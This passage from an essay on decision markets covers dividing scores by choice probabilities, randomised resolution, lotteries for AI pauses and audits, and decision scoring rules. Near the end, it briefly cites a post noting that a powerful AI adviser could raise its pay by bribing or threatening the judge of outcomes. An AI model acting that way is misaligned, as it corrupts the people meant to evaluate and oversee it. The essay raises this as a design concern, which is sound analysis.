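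Chen and colleagues found a way to keep the deduction. The sponsor starts with any strictly proper scoring rule for ordinary forecasts. After the market closes, the final forecasts determine a probability for each option, and the decision maker picks an option at random using those probabilities. The sponsor then divides every score, for both new forecasts and the ones they replaced, by the probability of the chosen option.

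To prove that this works, write dᵢ for the final probability of option i, and s(r, q) for the average score of a forecast r when the true chance is q. A trader who believes qᵢ changes each forecast from mᵢ to rᵢ. Her expected payment is

sum of dᵢ × (1/dᵢ) × [s(rᵢ, qᵢ) − s(mᵢ, qᵢ)]

= sum of [s(rᵢ, qᵢ) − s(mᵢ, qᵢ)]

which is highest only when every rᵢ equals qᵢ, because the scoring rule is strictly proper.

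The choice probabilities cancel, so the trader can't raise her expected payment by influencing the choice. Her expected payment is the same as if the decision maker could try every option and each had its own prediction market. In the example with forecasts of 80% and 70%, dividing by the final probabilities turns the certain gain of 0.005 into an average loss of 0.005.

In the 2014 article, Chen and colleagues compare the decision maker to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each exam. If some questions are more likely to be marked, students will concentrate on those. Dividing the mark by the question's chance of being chosen makes the expected grade the same as if the assistant had marked every question.

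In the invented choice between two AI safety rules, the market put the chance of avoiding a disaster at 80% under the testing rule and 20% under the licensing rule. An analyst believed the true chances were 80% and 75%. The regulator now has a 95% chance of adopting the rule with the higher closing price and a 5% chance of adopting the other. A forecast p scores 2p − p² if there is no disaster and −p² if there is one.

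| Invented example | Honest forecast for licensing, 75% | Exaggerated forecast, 81% |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the regulator adopts licensing | 5% | 95% |
| Multiplier for scores on licensing | 20 | 1.05 |
| Analyst's gain: licensing, no disaster | 11.55 | 0.64 |
| Analyst's gain: licensing, disaster | −10.45 | −0.65 |
| Analyst's gain: testing | 0 | 0 |
| Average gain | 0.3025 | 0.2989 |

She now does better by forecasting honestly. In a market the size of the earlier one, where a score of 1 is worth $5,000, she earns $1,512.50 on average if she is honest and $1,500 if she pushes licensing to just above 80%, so the $12.50 she overpays is now a loss.

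Othman and Sandholm had remarked that a small random chance of taking another option does not help, which is true of ordinary scores. If the regulator used the 95% and 5% draw without dividing the scores, the analyst would earn 0.05 × 0.3025, or about 0.015, by being honest. She would earn almost 19 times as much, 0.95 × 0.2989 or about 0.284, by forecasting 81%. Without the division, she would earn more by being honest only if the regulator had at least a 49.8% chance of choosing the lower-priced rule, and the prices would then have almost no influence on the choice. With the division, she earns more by being honest even if that chance is tiny.

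The division would also correct the price of the trick coin in Bailey's market on Manifold. An ordinary bet on that coin, which has a 59% chance of always landing heads, is worth 93 cents if the organiser flips the wrong coin in 10% of cases by chance. Now suppose that gains and losses count ten times over when the organiser flips the coin with the lower closing price, and 1.11 times over otherwise. For someone who buys at a price x, the expected gain is

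0.59 × 0.9 × 1.11 × (1 − x) − 0.41 × 0.1 × 10 × x = 0.59 − x

so the fair price is 59 cents, the coin's true chance of landing heads. An early buyer's bet still counts less often if the news is bad, but it then counts for correspondingly more.

Wang and Pfeiffer achieve the same expected payments with contracts. Each contract on the chosen option pays $1 divided by that option's probability of being chosen if the predicted outcome follows. Contracts on the other options pay nothing, and their holders get no refund. Suppose licensing has a 5% chance of adoption and, if adopted, a 75% chance of preventing a disaster. A contract on its success would pay $20, so it is worth 0.05 × 0.75 × $20, or 75 cents.

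They also point out that traders don't need to know the decision rule, because the choice probabilities don't affect what they expect to earn. Traders only need to trust that every option has some chance of being chosen. The 2014 article adds that the decision maker can wait until the market closes before setting the probabilities, as long as none is zero.

### Why every option needs a chance

Othman and Sandholm's impossibility argument also applies to a market whose decision rule is partly random but can still give an option zero probability. If two analysts disagree only about licensing, and both expect closing prices at which the regulator will certainly adopt testing, the same report is best for both, so at least one analyst's best report is dishonest.

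This holds even for payment formulas that account for the choice probabilities, so Chen and colleagues conclude that a strictly proper decision market needs full support. Unlike with a lone expert, the requirement has no exceptions, because a trader's own report may not determine the choice.

They also show that a sponsor cannot avoid the large multipliers by choosing a different scoring rule. In every strictly proper decision market whose scores change smoothly with the forecasts, a trader's actual payment responds more strongly to her forecast the less likely the choice was.

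In the example, suppose the analyst honestly raises the forecast for licensing from 20% to 75%, and the 5% draw then comes up. She receives $57,750 if there is no disaster and owes $52,250 if there is one. If the chance of the draw were 1%, she would receive $288,750 or owe $261,250. Her expected profit is $1,512.50 in both cases, because the payments in the second case are five times as large but one-fifth as likely.

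The sponsor's greatest possible loss grows in the same way. If the forecast for licensing starts at 20% and can end anywhere up to 100%, the sponsor may owe up to 0.64 × $5,000 divided by the probability of the draw. That is $64,000 at 5%, $320,000 at 1% and $3.2 million at 0.1%. If a decision rule lets forecasts push an option's probability arbitrarily close to zero, the possible loss has no upper limit. A sponsor with a fixed budget therefore has to set a minimum probability for each option.

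Chen and colleagues describe how to find the minimum probability for each option. The sponsor calculates the most it could owe on that option under the final forecasts, before payouts are divided by the option's probability, and divides that amount by the budget. At a final forecast of 75%, this maximum is $2,887.50 for licensing. With a budget of $57,750, licensing must have at least a 5% chance of being chosen, and with half that budget it must have at least 10%. If the minimum probabilities of all the options add up to more than 100%, the budget is too small.

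After giving each option its minimum probability, the sponsor should give the rest to the option it likes best. The average payment to traders doesn't depend on the choice probabilities, so giving a worse option more than its minimum saves no money. If the regulator adopts testing 95% of the time and licensing 5% of the time, and their true chances of success are 80% and 75%, the average risk of disaster is a quarter of a percentage point higher than if it always adopted testing. A larger budget would reduce this added risk. A separate problem is that a regulator might not adopt the worse rule when the draw selected it.

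### What the proof takes for granted

The proof covers one trade at a time, so a trader who plans to return may still gain by bluffing, as in an ordinary prediction market. Theorists have partly addressed this problem for ordinary markets, with models in which equilibrium prices eventually reflect everything traders know, even if all of them plan ahead.

According to the 2014 article, this result carries over to weighted decision markets if a trader's information about one option is irrelevant to the others. Evidence about AI policy will often not meet this condition. If a laboratory's tests show that its models are more dangerous than people thought, disaster is probably more likely than they thought, with or without a pause. The article leaves open how well prices reflect traders' information in such cases.

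Chen and colleagues also assume that traders have no interest in the choice beyond their bets. The division removes only the reasons to lie that come from the market's own payments, so the random draw hardly protects a regulator from lobbyists. In the two-rule example, moving licensing from 75% to just above 80% costs the analyst $12.50 on average and raises licensing's chance of adoption from 5% to 95%. She therefore has a reason to lie if she would gain more than about $14 from its adoption, perhaps because she owns shares in a company that would benefit.

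A further assumption is that a forecast affects the outcome only by affecting the choice. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, show that if a forecast can affect the outcome in some other way, a correct forecast may not exist. Suppose AI companies see the market price for a disaster conditional on no pause. If it is 10% or more, they become careful and the risk falls to 6%. If it is lower, they relax and the risk is 12%. Any price below 10% is then too low, and any price of 10% or more is too high.

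A similar difficulty arises when a hidden cause affects both the choice and the outcome, because what a choice reveals can depend on earlier forecasts. A government's decision to pause is unsurprising if prices favour a pause, but if it pauses when prices are strongly against doing so, traders should suspect that it knows of some danger.

Chen and colleagues' model excludes such causes. The decision maker's choice depends only on the final forecasts and on chance, so Hanson's sequence, in which news arrives after the prices and changes the decision, can't occur. News can influence the choice only if traders act on it before the market closes. The theorem therefore solves the problem of dishonest forecasts in a setting without outside confounding. It doesn't show that dividing the scores will remove such confounding where it exists.

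In the invented pause example, the government pauses in 20 of the 100 worlds, mostly after a serious incident. A sponsor might treat this as a random draw with a 20% chance of a pause, and multiply scores in the pause arm by 5 and scores in the other arm by 1.25. But multiplying all the scores in an arm by the same number doesn't change which forecast earns the most there, so the best forecasts are still 16% with a pause and 9% without one, even though a pause cuts the risk from 12% to 8%.

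The division can correct for an incident only if the sponsor uses different divisors in different worlds. Suppose the government waits to see whether there is an incident and then draws lots, with a 60% chance of a pause if there was one and a 1 in 15 chance if there wasn't. It still pauses in 15 of the 25 worlds with an incident and 5 of the other 75, on average. The sponsor now multiplies scores in the pause arm by 1.67 after an incident and by 15 otherwise. The 15 pauses that follow an incident then count as much as 25 worlds, and the other five count as much as 75. The best forecast for the pause arm is

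0.25 × 20% + 0.75 × 4% = 8%

which is the causal figure. The same method gives 12% for the other arm.

A government can therefore use secret intelligence to set the odds of a pause without biasing the prices, as long as it really draws lots and the sponsor divides by the odds the government used. This doesn't work if officials simply pause after the 15 most alarming incidents. The chance of a pause is then 100% after those incidents and zero after the other ten, and the 60% is only the average. Whatever number the sponsor divides by, it can't learn what a pause would have done after those ten.

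## Running a market that counts only when the choice is random

Dividing payouts by the odds of each choice works only if the decision maker chooses by lottery every time. Dynomight proposes a design that leaves her free to choose in most cases. She rolls a twenty-sided die. If it lands on any number from 1 to 19, she chooses as she likes and all bets are refunded. If it lands on 20, she chooses by coin toss and the bets count. Designs in which bets count only, or partly, when the choice was random are called randomised resolution.

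### The twenty-sided die

A government considering a pause in AI training would go through these steps:

1. It publishes the two options, the exact outcome, the dates, the odds of the draw and the public source of random numbers it will use.
2. Traders bet on a disaster in two arms, "if the coin orders a pause" and "if the coin orders no pause".
3. The market closes when the government is ready to decide.
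4. Someone whom the traders trust rolls the die.
5. On 1 to 19, the exchange refunds every bet. The government then decides, using the prices and anything else it knows.
6. On a 20, the coin decides. The exchange refunds the arm that the coin rejected and pays the other according to what happens.

In the invented example, the government mostly pauses after a serious incident. A coin flip doesn't depend on whether there has been an incident, so one precedes the flip in a quarter of cases, whether or not it results in a pause. The disaster contract therefore trades at the causal probabilities, 8% with a pause and 12% without, and nobody has to identify the incident as a confounder.

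When prices determine the choice, traders have a reason to misrepresent their beliefs in order to influence it. Randomizing also removes that reason, because a bet counts only if the choice was random, and trades can't affect a random choice.

Hanson described a similar scheme in a 2006 article, which he quotes in *Decision Selection Bias*. The decision maker rolls two six-sided dice and tosses a coin only if both show one, so each arm counts on average once in 72 decisions.

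### Why the other bets have to be void

Suppose the government uses the same die and coin, but the exchange settles bets on every decision, including those the government makes itself. In 100 cases, the government would deliberately pause 19 times, with 3.04 disasters, and the coin would add 2.5 pauses, with 0.2 disasters. The pause arm would trade at 3.24 / 21.5, or about 15.1%, and the other arm at about 9.1%. These prices are close to the original 16% and 9%, and still make the pause look dangerous. The government would have to use the coin for about 51% of all decisions before the pause price fell below the other.

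Hanson proposes that a futarchy randomly reject 5% of the proposals it would otherwise accept, because dropping a planned change is usually less harmful than making an unwanted one. He expects this to give good estimates for rejection but to leave some selection in the estimates for acceptance. A commenter asked whether the bets would have to be conditional on the rejection being random.

In the pause example, a lottery that blocks 5% of planned pauses would block one of the 20. If bets on "no pause" count in all 81 worlds without a pause, their price is 9.2%. If they count only when the lottery blocked a pause, their price is 24%, which is the risk that the pausing worlds would have had without a pause. An ordinary market can't price that risk because every planned pause goes ahead, whereas the lottery stops a few of them.

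| Design (invented example) | Disaster if pause | Disaster if no pause |
|---|---|---|
| The government decides and all bets count | 16% | 9% |
| A 5% lottery, and all bets count | 15.1% | 9.1% |
| A 5% lottery, and only its bets count | 8% | 12% |
| Random refusals, and "no pause" counts only after one | 16% | 24% |

The design in the last row is better than Hanson suggests. Both its prices are for worlds in which the government had decided to pause, so the eight-point difference is the true effect of the pause in those worlds. It doesn't measure what a pause would do at other times. Refusing to carry out a planned pause can also be risky, because training continues, often just after an alarming incident.

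### Raising the stakes on unlikely choices

Dynomight's other design handles appeals from commenters Scott Alexander has banned. Suppose Alexander wants to read only the appeals that the market gives more than a 25% chance of success. If he voided bets on the rest, sellers would stay away and prices would be too high. Instead, he reads every appeal whose market closes above 25%, and on those a trader might win $1 if the commenter gets back in and lose $4 otherwise. If the market closes lower, he rolls a ten-sided die, which gives the appeal a one in ten chance of being read. If he reads it, the trader wins $10 or loses $40. Otherwise, he voids the bets.

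A bet with a one-in-ten chance of counting, at ten times the stake, has the same expected value as a bet that is certain to count. Traders therefore gain nothing by pushing a price over the threshold between the two cases. Dividing the stake by the probability that the bet counts, here 1 or 1/10, is what keeps traders honest in a decision market.

Reweighting lets far more bets count than the twenty-sided die does, but Alexander gives up his discretion. If he skips an appeal because a friend has warned him about its author, selection returns. With the die, he could do that safely on 19 of the 20 faces. Reweighted bets therefore suit routine decisions that someone is willing to hand over to a rule. Traders also need more money, since a person who would ordinarily risk $4 must be able to cover $40.

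### What the refunds cost traders

With the twenty-sided die, each arm counts only 2.5% of the time. Suppose the disaster contract in the no-pause arm costs 12 cents but is worth 14. A buyer gains 2 cents on average if her bet counts, so her expected gain is 0.05 cents. If she has to deposit her 12 cents a year before the draw, she gives up 0.48 cents in interest at 4%, nearly ten times her expected gain. Correcting a price that is too high is even less attractive, because a trader selling at 12 cents must deposit the 88 cents she could lose, and a year's interest on that is 3.5 cents.

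*Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate* makes the same complaint about ordinary conditional markets. Its example is a bet on war by 2030 that is void half the time and trades at 50% when the true probability is 80%. The article says correcting the price isn't worth the time when savings pay 4%, but a trader would expect to make 15 cents on each 50 cents staked, a return of 30%, while savings would earn about 22% in five years. If the bet counted only 2.5% of the time, the expected return would be 1.5%, less than five months' interest on savings.

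A sponsor can cut this cost by opening the market late. The exchange returns void bets as soon as the die is rolled, so if trading starts a week before the roll, the buyer in the pause market gives up only about 0.01 cents in interest by then. After the roll, money stays tied up only in the rare case that the bet counts. The exchange could also pay interest on deposits.

Neither measure pays for research. A trader who buys 10,000 of the underpriced contracts, for $1,200, expects to make $5.

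### Making a rare draw worth a trader's time

If she bought 40 times as many contracts, she could expect to make $200, the same as she would from 10,000 contracts that were certain to count. This would pay for some research, but she would need a $48,000 deposit and someone willing to sell her 400,000 contracts.

A sponsor can take the other side of traders' bets. *No, futarchy doesn't have this EDT flaw* considers a random draw that makes bets count only 0.1% of the time. A sponsor who would normally subsidise a market with $10,000 offers $10 million instead, and gets it back if the market is void. According to the post, the sponsor needn't own $10 million, because an insurer would put up the money for about $10,010.

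That fee looks much too low. An insurer with 1,000 such clients would collect $10.01 million, and if their draws were independent, it would have a 26% chance of owing $20 million or more. Even with a million clients, it would expect a profit of only $10 million, while chance would typically move its payouts by about $316 million in either direction. Commenters also objected that traders may want more than a thousandfold increase in rewards to accept a thousandth of the chance of collecting them, and that money tied up in a market that almost never counts could be earning interest in Treasury bills.

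Linking the draws solves most of this. One commenter suggests running 1,000 markets on different questions and announcing that exactly one, drawn at random, will count. The sponsors together owe $10 million, or $10,000 each, and need no insurer. Traders can use the same deposit in all 1,000 markets, because they can lose it in only one. Dynomight had proposed something similar for science. A funder would collect 100 proposals for expensive randomised trials, open a market on the result of each, run five trials chosen at random, and refund the bets on the rest. The prices would help the funder choose which of the other trials to run.

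*Random Selection for Scaling Standards* (Abramowicz, 2021) applies the principle to law. A government wants to compensate everyone whom a climate law hurts unusually badly, but it can't hold millions of hearings. Under the proposal, people sell their claims to competing firms, a tribunal carefully judges about 1,000 claims drawn at random, and the firms holding those claims share the whole fund in proportion to the tribunal's valuations. With a $1 trillion fund and, say, 10 million claims, a drawn claim would be worth $1 billion on average. Each claim would have a 1 in 10,000 chance of being drawn, so an average claim would sell for up to $100,000. Firms would have good reason to examine each claim before buying it, even though the tribunal would never see most of them. They could also spread their risk by holding many claims, as a trader in 1,000 linked markets could.

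Where draws aren't linked, a trader could use claims on the lottery as her deposit. A commenter on the essay that introduced the bronze-bull example suggested this. For the die, a provider would sell claims that pay $1 if the draw selects a given arm, which are worth 2.5 cents each. To back a 12-cent purchase, a trader needs claims that will pay 12 cents if her bet counts, and those cost 0.3 cents. She expects to gain 0.05 cents on that, a return of about 17%, the same as on an ordinary contract bought at 12 cents and worth 14. She can't default, because the claims pay exactly when she needs the money. The provider still needs reserves, but a dollar can back claims on many arms if only one of them can win.

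### Contracts that pay more and give no refund

Wang and Pfeiffer designed contracts that combine the bet and the lottery claim, paying $1 divided by the chance of the chosen option. They assume that some option always comes up and counts, but the same contract works with the die. It would pay $40 if the die lands on 20, the coin flip selects no pause and a disaster follows. At a 12% risk of disaster, it is worth 0.025 × 0.12 × $40, or 12 cents. A trader who knows that the risk is 14% expects to make 2 cents on her 12, the same as she would without the lottery.

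She also can't lose more than she paid, as she could in a market that pays by weighted scores. Wang and Pfeiffer give an example with two options, in which a trader moves one forecast from 50% to 88% and another from 50% to 27%. If the first option has a 5% chance of being chosen, their formulas give these worst cases:

| | Trader's largest loss | Sponsor's largest loss |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted scores | $28.70 | $11.30 |
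| Contracts without a refund | $2.05 | $37.90 |

The sponsor takes over the risk, which has no fixed limit. A trader can buy one contract on "disaster" and one on "no disaster" in the same arm for $1 in total, and the pair pays $40 if the draw selects that arm. If she buys 10,000 pairs, the sponsor could owe $400,000. These purchases leave the forecast unchanged, so the sponsor learns nothing about AI from them.

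Wang and Pfeiffer show that the sponsor can limit its loss by buying contracts from traders instead of selling to them. The traders then owe money if the contracts they sold win, so the exchange has to check that they can pay. Alternatively, outside insurers can sell the matching pairs and carry the risk of the draw, while ordinary traders bet on the outcome, though Wang and Pfeiffer accept that insurers would want a fee.

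*Futarchy would be better with combinatorial markets* (2025) also recommends replacing refunds with contracts that cover the decision and the outcome together. Othman and Sandholm objected that traders could profit from such contracts by betting on a decision and then changing it. A fixed lottery prevents this because trades can't affect its odds.

Another reason for caution is that bettors tend to overvalue long shots, and only about one in 330 "disaster if no pause" contracts would pay. A refund at least lets traders think about a 12% risk instead of a 0.3% one.

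### How the draw can fail

The prices depend on what traders expect the government to do if it dislikes the result of the coin flip. Suppose that when the result is a pause and there has been no incident, the government complies only one time in five. When the result is no pause and there has been an incident, it pauses anyway in 15 of 25 cases. If the exchange voided bets whenever the government disregarded the result, the prices would be 14% with a pause and 8.8% without, so selection would again bias them.

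The exchange should instead settle bets by the policy the coin flip assigned, whether or not the government complied. The prices would then be 9.2% and 10.5%. Their difference understates the benefit of a pause, because some assignments don't change what the government does, but it has the right sign. Medical researchers analyse trials the same way when patients stop taking the drug they were assigned.

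The sponsor can easily detect low trust by opening a small market on whether the government will obey each order. In this example, those contracts would trade at 40% for an order to pause and 85% for an order not to pause. If traders thought the government would ignore the coin completely, both disaster contracts would trade at the overall risk of 10.4%.

Some policies work differently when they are chosen deliberately rather than at random. A government that pauses because it is alarmed will probably enforce the pause, and companies that share its alarm may comply willingly. If a coin flip decided the pause, those companies might challenge it in court. The market price would then be correct for a half-hearted pause but would underestimate how well a determined one would work.

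The lottery can also make a policy look too good. Companies that expect a deliberate pause may rush through risky training runs before it starts. They can't predict the coin flip, so any rush is equally common whether or not the coin picks the pause, and the difference between the prices leaves out the harm from rushing. A sponsor who runs many draws can look for such problems by comparing enforcement and compliance after random and deliberate decisions. Keeping the die's result secret would make companies treat random and deliberate decisions alike, but the exchange then couldn't refund anyone until the outcome was known.

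When a lottery covers many cases, treating one can affect another. If an audit of one AI model leads its developer to fix all its models, the unaudited ones will improve too, and the audit will look less useful than it is. If attackers respond to the audit by moving to unaudited models, it will look more useful than it is. A warning sign is that unaudited models do better or worse when more of the models around them have been audited. Choosing whole companies in the lottery, instead of single models, prevents the first problem but not the second.

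Random choices can be too rare to make the market worth anyone's attention. If prices stay at their opening level after important public news, that is a sign of this problem.

Whoever writes the list of options can also change the lottery's odds. If every listed option has the same chance, listing two nearly identical versions of a pause beside "no pause" raises the chance of a pause from one half to two thirds. A commenter on *No, futarchy doesn't have this EDT flaw* suggested giving less weight to options that look terrible, as long as prices don't affect the weights. The original poster worried that any reasoning about weights might bring back the link between the choice and its causes. Unequal weights are harmless if the sponsor fixes them before trading opens. If officials set them later, using secret information about the danger, the exchange has to divide payouts by those weights.

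### Whether money can buy the decision

The bronze-bull essay argues that randomisation can't fix futarchy. It says that a small lottery barely reduces the bias if all bets count, and the 15.1% and 9.1% above support this. It predicts that if bets count only after a random choice, the market will go to the highest bidder.

In the essay's example, two firms compete for a public contract, and the worse firm is richer. Bets count only in the 1% of cases when the choice is random. In the other 99%, officials award the contract to the firm with the higher market price 80% of the time. If the richer firm keeps its own price higher, it wins the contract in 79.2% of cases and risks its bets in only 0.5%. By the essay's calculation, the firm could stake up to about 160 times the contract's value and still expect to profit. An honest trader who wanted to correct the price would have to tie up as much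 money for a 0.5% chance of being paid.

The replies deal with the honest trader's problem. If the sponsor multiplies the stakes and traders can share one deposit across many markets, or buy lottery claims, an honest trader earns the same return on her money as in an ordinary market. The richer firm then has to keep buying from everyone who thinks its price is too high, at an expected loss equal to their expected gain.

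This makes the market no easier to manipulate than an ordinary one, though even an ordinary market can sometimes be manipulated cheaply. Under the quadratic rule, someone who shifts a price by five points loses on average 0.0025 times the market's scale, after allowing for the chance that the bets count. If a firm stood to gain $1 million from that shift and nobody traded against it, the scale would have to be $400 million to deter it. Officials therefore shouldn't follow prices automatically when an interested party may be trading. They can bar bidders from the market, require large traders to identify themselves, and ask for evidence when one buyer is keeping a price high.

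When bets count only if the choice is random, prices influence only the decisions on which bets are void, so traders need not allow for that influence. The essay's claim that prices stop measuring causal effects whenever they predictably influence decisions is therefore wrong for this design. The firm distorts its price because it wants the contract, not because the bets reward it for doing so.

A government using the die can follow the prices in 19 cases out of 20, so the market can still influence policy. This contradicts the essay's claim that the only alternative is a market with no influence, which would be just a randomised trial that people can bet on.

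### Where bets have already depended on a draw

Replication Markets, a forecasting project that began in 2019, let people bet on whether published findings would hold up if other researchers repeated the studies. Dreber (2019), in *You are invited to join Replication Markets*, invited forecasters to judge 3,000 claims from the social and behavioural sciences, of which an independent team would choose about 200 at random for testing. Each claim therefore had about a 7% chance of being tested. The random draw kept the organisers from testing only the most doubtful claims. The project is evidence that a draw can support forecasting even when it selects few of the claims, but because the draw didn't choose between policies, the project isn't evidence that a decision maker will obey a draw that does.

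The blogger niplav (2023) came closer to a decision market with a series of markets on possible self-experiments, citing Dynomight's proposal as the model. One of them, *By How Much Does Intermittent Fasting Improve Happiness*, was about a trial with 25 periods of fasting and 25 of normal eating, in random order. niplav promised more than ten such markets, and would run the "best" experiment, probably the one with the highest expected effect, and another chosen at random, then void the markets on the rest.

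These rules don't fully remove selection between the experiments. A bet on the leading experiment always counts, but a bet on any other experiment counts only if that experiment is drawn. If evidence might appear before the choice, traders have a reason to overpay for an experiment with very uncertain results, as they did for the trick coin. niplav could have prevented this by paying out only on the randomly drawn experiment, or by multiplying the stakes on that experiment.

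niplav ran two of the experiments, one on vitamin D₃ and one on the Pomodoro method of working in short timed sessions. niplav and Claude+ (2024), in *0.836 Bits of Evidence In Favor of Futarchy*, written with an AI system as co-author, report scores of −0.333 and −0.326 for the two markets. Random guessing would have scored about −0.69, and someone who gave the actual result a 72% chance would have scored about −0.33. Two good scores could easily be luck.

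A commenter on niplav's forum post about the project, *Using prediction platforms to select quantified self*, warned that effects can build up or lag from one period to the next, and that people get better at a task by repeating it. This is the same spillover problem, but between periods of one person's life instead of between companies.

### Which AI decisions could be left to chance

A lottery is easiest to accept when there are many similar cases, a mistake in one of them is tolerable, and the decision maker controls the choice.

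| Decision | Main obstacle to a lottery | What could be drawn by lot |
|---|---|---|
| National pause | One case, with very high stakes | Very little |
| AI law | It applies to everyone | Which companies face a new duty first |
| Staged release of a model | Harm can spread beyond the users who have access | Which customers get access first |
| Deeper audits | Audits of one model can affect others | Which companies get an audit |

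The twenty-sided die gives a government a 2.5% chance of having to forgo a pause. If there had just been an incident, obeying the die would mean accepting a 30% risk of disaster instead of 20%, and few traders would expect the government to obey. Dynomight recommends the die but hopes that NATO won't use one to decide on a no-fly zone.

A decision maker also can't randomise other people's choices. One commenter wanted to know how a lawsuit by Apple would end, but had no way to make Apple sue at random. Similarly, a government can't randomise whether a rival country pauses. If a policy needs someone else's agreement, the government can only randomise its own attempt to get it. For example, a lottery could decide whether the government proposes an AI treaty, but not whether both sides sign one.

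A legislature is unlikely to decide by lottery whether to pass a law, but it could use a lottery to phase one in. If a licensing duty will cover every large developer within two years, a lottery could decide which ones start in the first year. Bets on the companies in the lottery would count, and they would estimate the effect of starting a year early.

A laboratory that is releasing a model in stages could randomize the order in which business customers get access. This could show how access affects each customer's security incidents, but not how a full release affects the chance of a catastrophe, because a catastrophe could harm people with and without access.

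### A lottery for audits

In this hypothetical design, a regulator supervises 200 AI developers and can carry out 40 deep audits a year. It has already set aside the developers it feels obliged to audit. It wants to know how much auditing each of the others would help.

| Part of the design | Rule |
|---|---|
| Unit | One developer, including all its models |
| Lottery | Draw 20 of the 200 developers; 10 get an audit and 10 do not |
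| Other audits | The regulator chooses 30 of the remaining 180 developers, using the prices and its own judgment |
| Outcome | Outside testers get past the safeguards of the developer's main model in a fixed two-day test |
| Dates | Trading 1–14 March 2027; draw on 15 March; audits finished by 30 June; tests in September; payment on 1 October |
| Bets | Two arms for each developer; bets on the 180 developers outside the lottery are void |

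The testers mustn't know which developers had an audit. The outcome also can't be the number of flaws anyone finds by September, because the flaws auditors find would make the audited developers look worse.

Suppose market prices imply that one developer's model has a 35% chance of failing without an audit and 33% with one, while another's has 30% and 12%. An audit would lower the chance of failure by 2 percentage points at the first developer and 18 at the second, but a regulator that ranked developers by risk would audit the first.

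If the regulator pays by the quadratic rule and multiplies scores by $20,000, a trader who correctly moves a price by 20 points earns $800 on average when the arm counts. Each arm has a 5% chance of counting, so the trader expects $40. That is too little to pay for a study of one company, but someone who understands why audits help a certain type of developer might correct 50 prices and expect $2,000.

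The draw always selects exactly 20 arms, so the regulator knows the most it could owe. If every forecast opens at 30%, the regulator can owe at most $9,800 an arm, or $196,000 in all, and it will almost certainly owe much less. The 20 tests add $100,000, at $5,000 each. If an audit costs $100,000, the market and the tests together add at most 7.4% to the $4 million audit budget.

The larger loss comes from audits that are assigned badly because the choice is random. Suppose the regulator's own choices lower a developer's chance of failing by 20 points on average, and random choices lower it by 12. Replacing ten chosen audits with random ones then leads to 0.8 more failures a year. To make up for that, the market has to improve the other 30 audits enough that each lowers the chance of failure by about 2.7 more points on average.

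Twenty test results are too few to show whether audits work. If 30% of unaudited models and 18% of audited ones fail on average, the true difference is 12 points, but the difference measured between two groups of ten will typically be off by about 19 points. The results are used to pay traders for accurate forecasts, and the regulator would need several years of draws to check how accurate the forecasts are.

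Developers who learn that they will be tested but not audited may prepare for the test. To prevent this, the regulator could keep the draw secret and refund the void bets only in September, if it pays traders interest for the wait. If it discovers that one of the ten unaudited developers is dangerous, it should audit that developer at once but still settle the bets according to the original draw.

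## Getting honest advice without acting at random

If a government refuses to let a lottery choose an AI policy, even one time in twenty, it can't give a single expert a strict incentive to be honest about every option. It can still get useful advice by other methods, but each has a drawback.

### Asking for a recommendation

Chen and colleagues imagine a company that has to choose between solar and wind energy. It offers one expert a percentage of the profit and asks her which to choose. She earns the most when the company does, so the company can simply follow her advice.

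A regulator makes no profit, but it can put a value on each outcome. Suppose it is choosing between a testing rule and a licensing rule for AI companies. It values a period without incidents at 1, a period with a minor incident at 0.6, and a disaster at 0. The expert believes the following:

| Invented example | No incident | Minor incident | Disaster | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing rule | 70% | 20% | 10% | 0.82 |
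| Licensing rule | 5% | 85% | 10% | 0.56 |

The testing rule is better, but an expert whom the regulator paid only for forecast accuracy would recommend licensing. Under the quadratic scoring rule for several outcomes, her expected score is 0.54 with testing and 0.735 with licensing, because licensing nearly always leads to a minor incident, which makes its outcome easier to forecast. *Decision Scoring Rules* (Oesterheld and Conitzer) gives a more extreme case, in which the expert recommends an option that is certain to turn out badly because she can forecast it perfectly.

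They prove that if a payment never rewards a bad recommendation, it can give the expert a strict reason to be honest about only two things: which option is best, and how good its result will be on average. The simplest such payment is

m × y − m²/2

where m is her forecast of the average value of the option she recommends, and y is the value of what happens. If the true average is v, she expects v²/2 − (v − m)²/2. She therefore does best by recommending the option with the highest v and reporting m = v. If the regulator multiplies the payment by $10,000, she expects $3,362 from recommending testing and $1,568 from recommending licensing.

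Oesterheld and Conitzer interpret such payments as shares in the decision maker's project. In the example, each share pays y dollars. The regulator sells the first for almost nothing and raises the price by a hundredth of a cent after each sale. The expert keeps buying until the price reaches 82 cents, which is what she thinks a share is worth. She buys 8,200 shares for $3,362, and their expected value is $6,724. The regulator can infer her forecast from the number of shares she buys.

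The regulator doesn't get a reliable estimate of the risk of disaster. If the expert said that testing had an 82% chance of no incident and an 18% chance of disaster, the average value would still be 0.82, and so would her expected payment. This matters less if the regulator cares only about disasters, because the average value is then the chance of avoiding one. In that case, the payment is half the amount given by Othman and Sandholm's formula for one expert.

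A regulator can split the work between two advisers. The first recommends an option and gets shares. After the regulator commits to that option, the second forecasts its outcomes under an ordinary scoring rule. The regulator then has an honest forecast of the disaster risk under the chosen option, but still no reliable forecast for the rejected one.

Chen and colleagues show that a payment can get an honest recommendation from one expert if and only if the decision maker never prefers a random mixture of options to the best of them. An official who thinks it fairer to toss a coin between two companies than to favour either doesn't meet this condition. No payment could make the coin toss the expert's most profitable recommendation, because the expert would expect to earn at least as much by recommending one of the companies.

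The shares also work less well with many experts. Oesterheld and Conitzer conclude that experts must not be able to sell shares short, because an expert who did so would profit if the project went badly and would therefore have a reason to recommend a bad option. But without short-selling, an expert who thinks the others are too optimistic cannot make money by correcting them.

A further objection concerns the values. *Safe predictive agents with joint scoring rules*, a post about Hudson's research, points out that a decision maker must either specify the values in advance, which is hard, or judge the result afterwards. In the second case, an adviser could earn more by bribing or threatening the judge. The post is mainly about powerful AI advisers, but a human adviser could do the same.

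### Setting forecasters against each other

Hudson's alternative doesn't require the decision maker to put a value on outcomes. Two or more forecasters report on every option, and the decision maker pays each one

her score − the average score of the others

for the option it takes. The scores come from any symmetric, strictly proper rule, such as the quadratic rule.

Suppose a government wants a rival country to sign an AI treaty. Offering trade concessions has a 50% chance of success, and threatening sanctions has a 25% chance. A lone forecaster would have a reason to understate the offer's chances, because the result of the threat is easier to forecast. If two forecasters both know the true chances, choosing the threat raises their scores equally, so neither gains an advantage over the other.

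The government also has to decide which forecaster to believe when the two disagree. In Hudson's main design, it uses the more favourable forecast for each option and then chooses the option that looks best. The table shows what one forecaster can expect under the quadratic rule if the other is honest.

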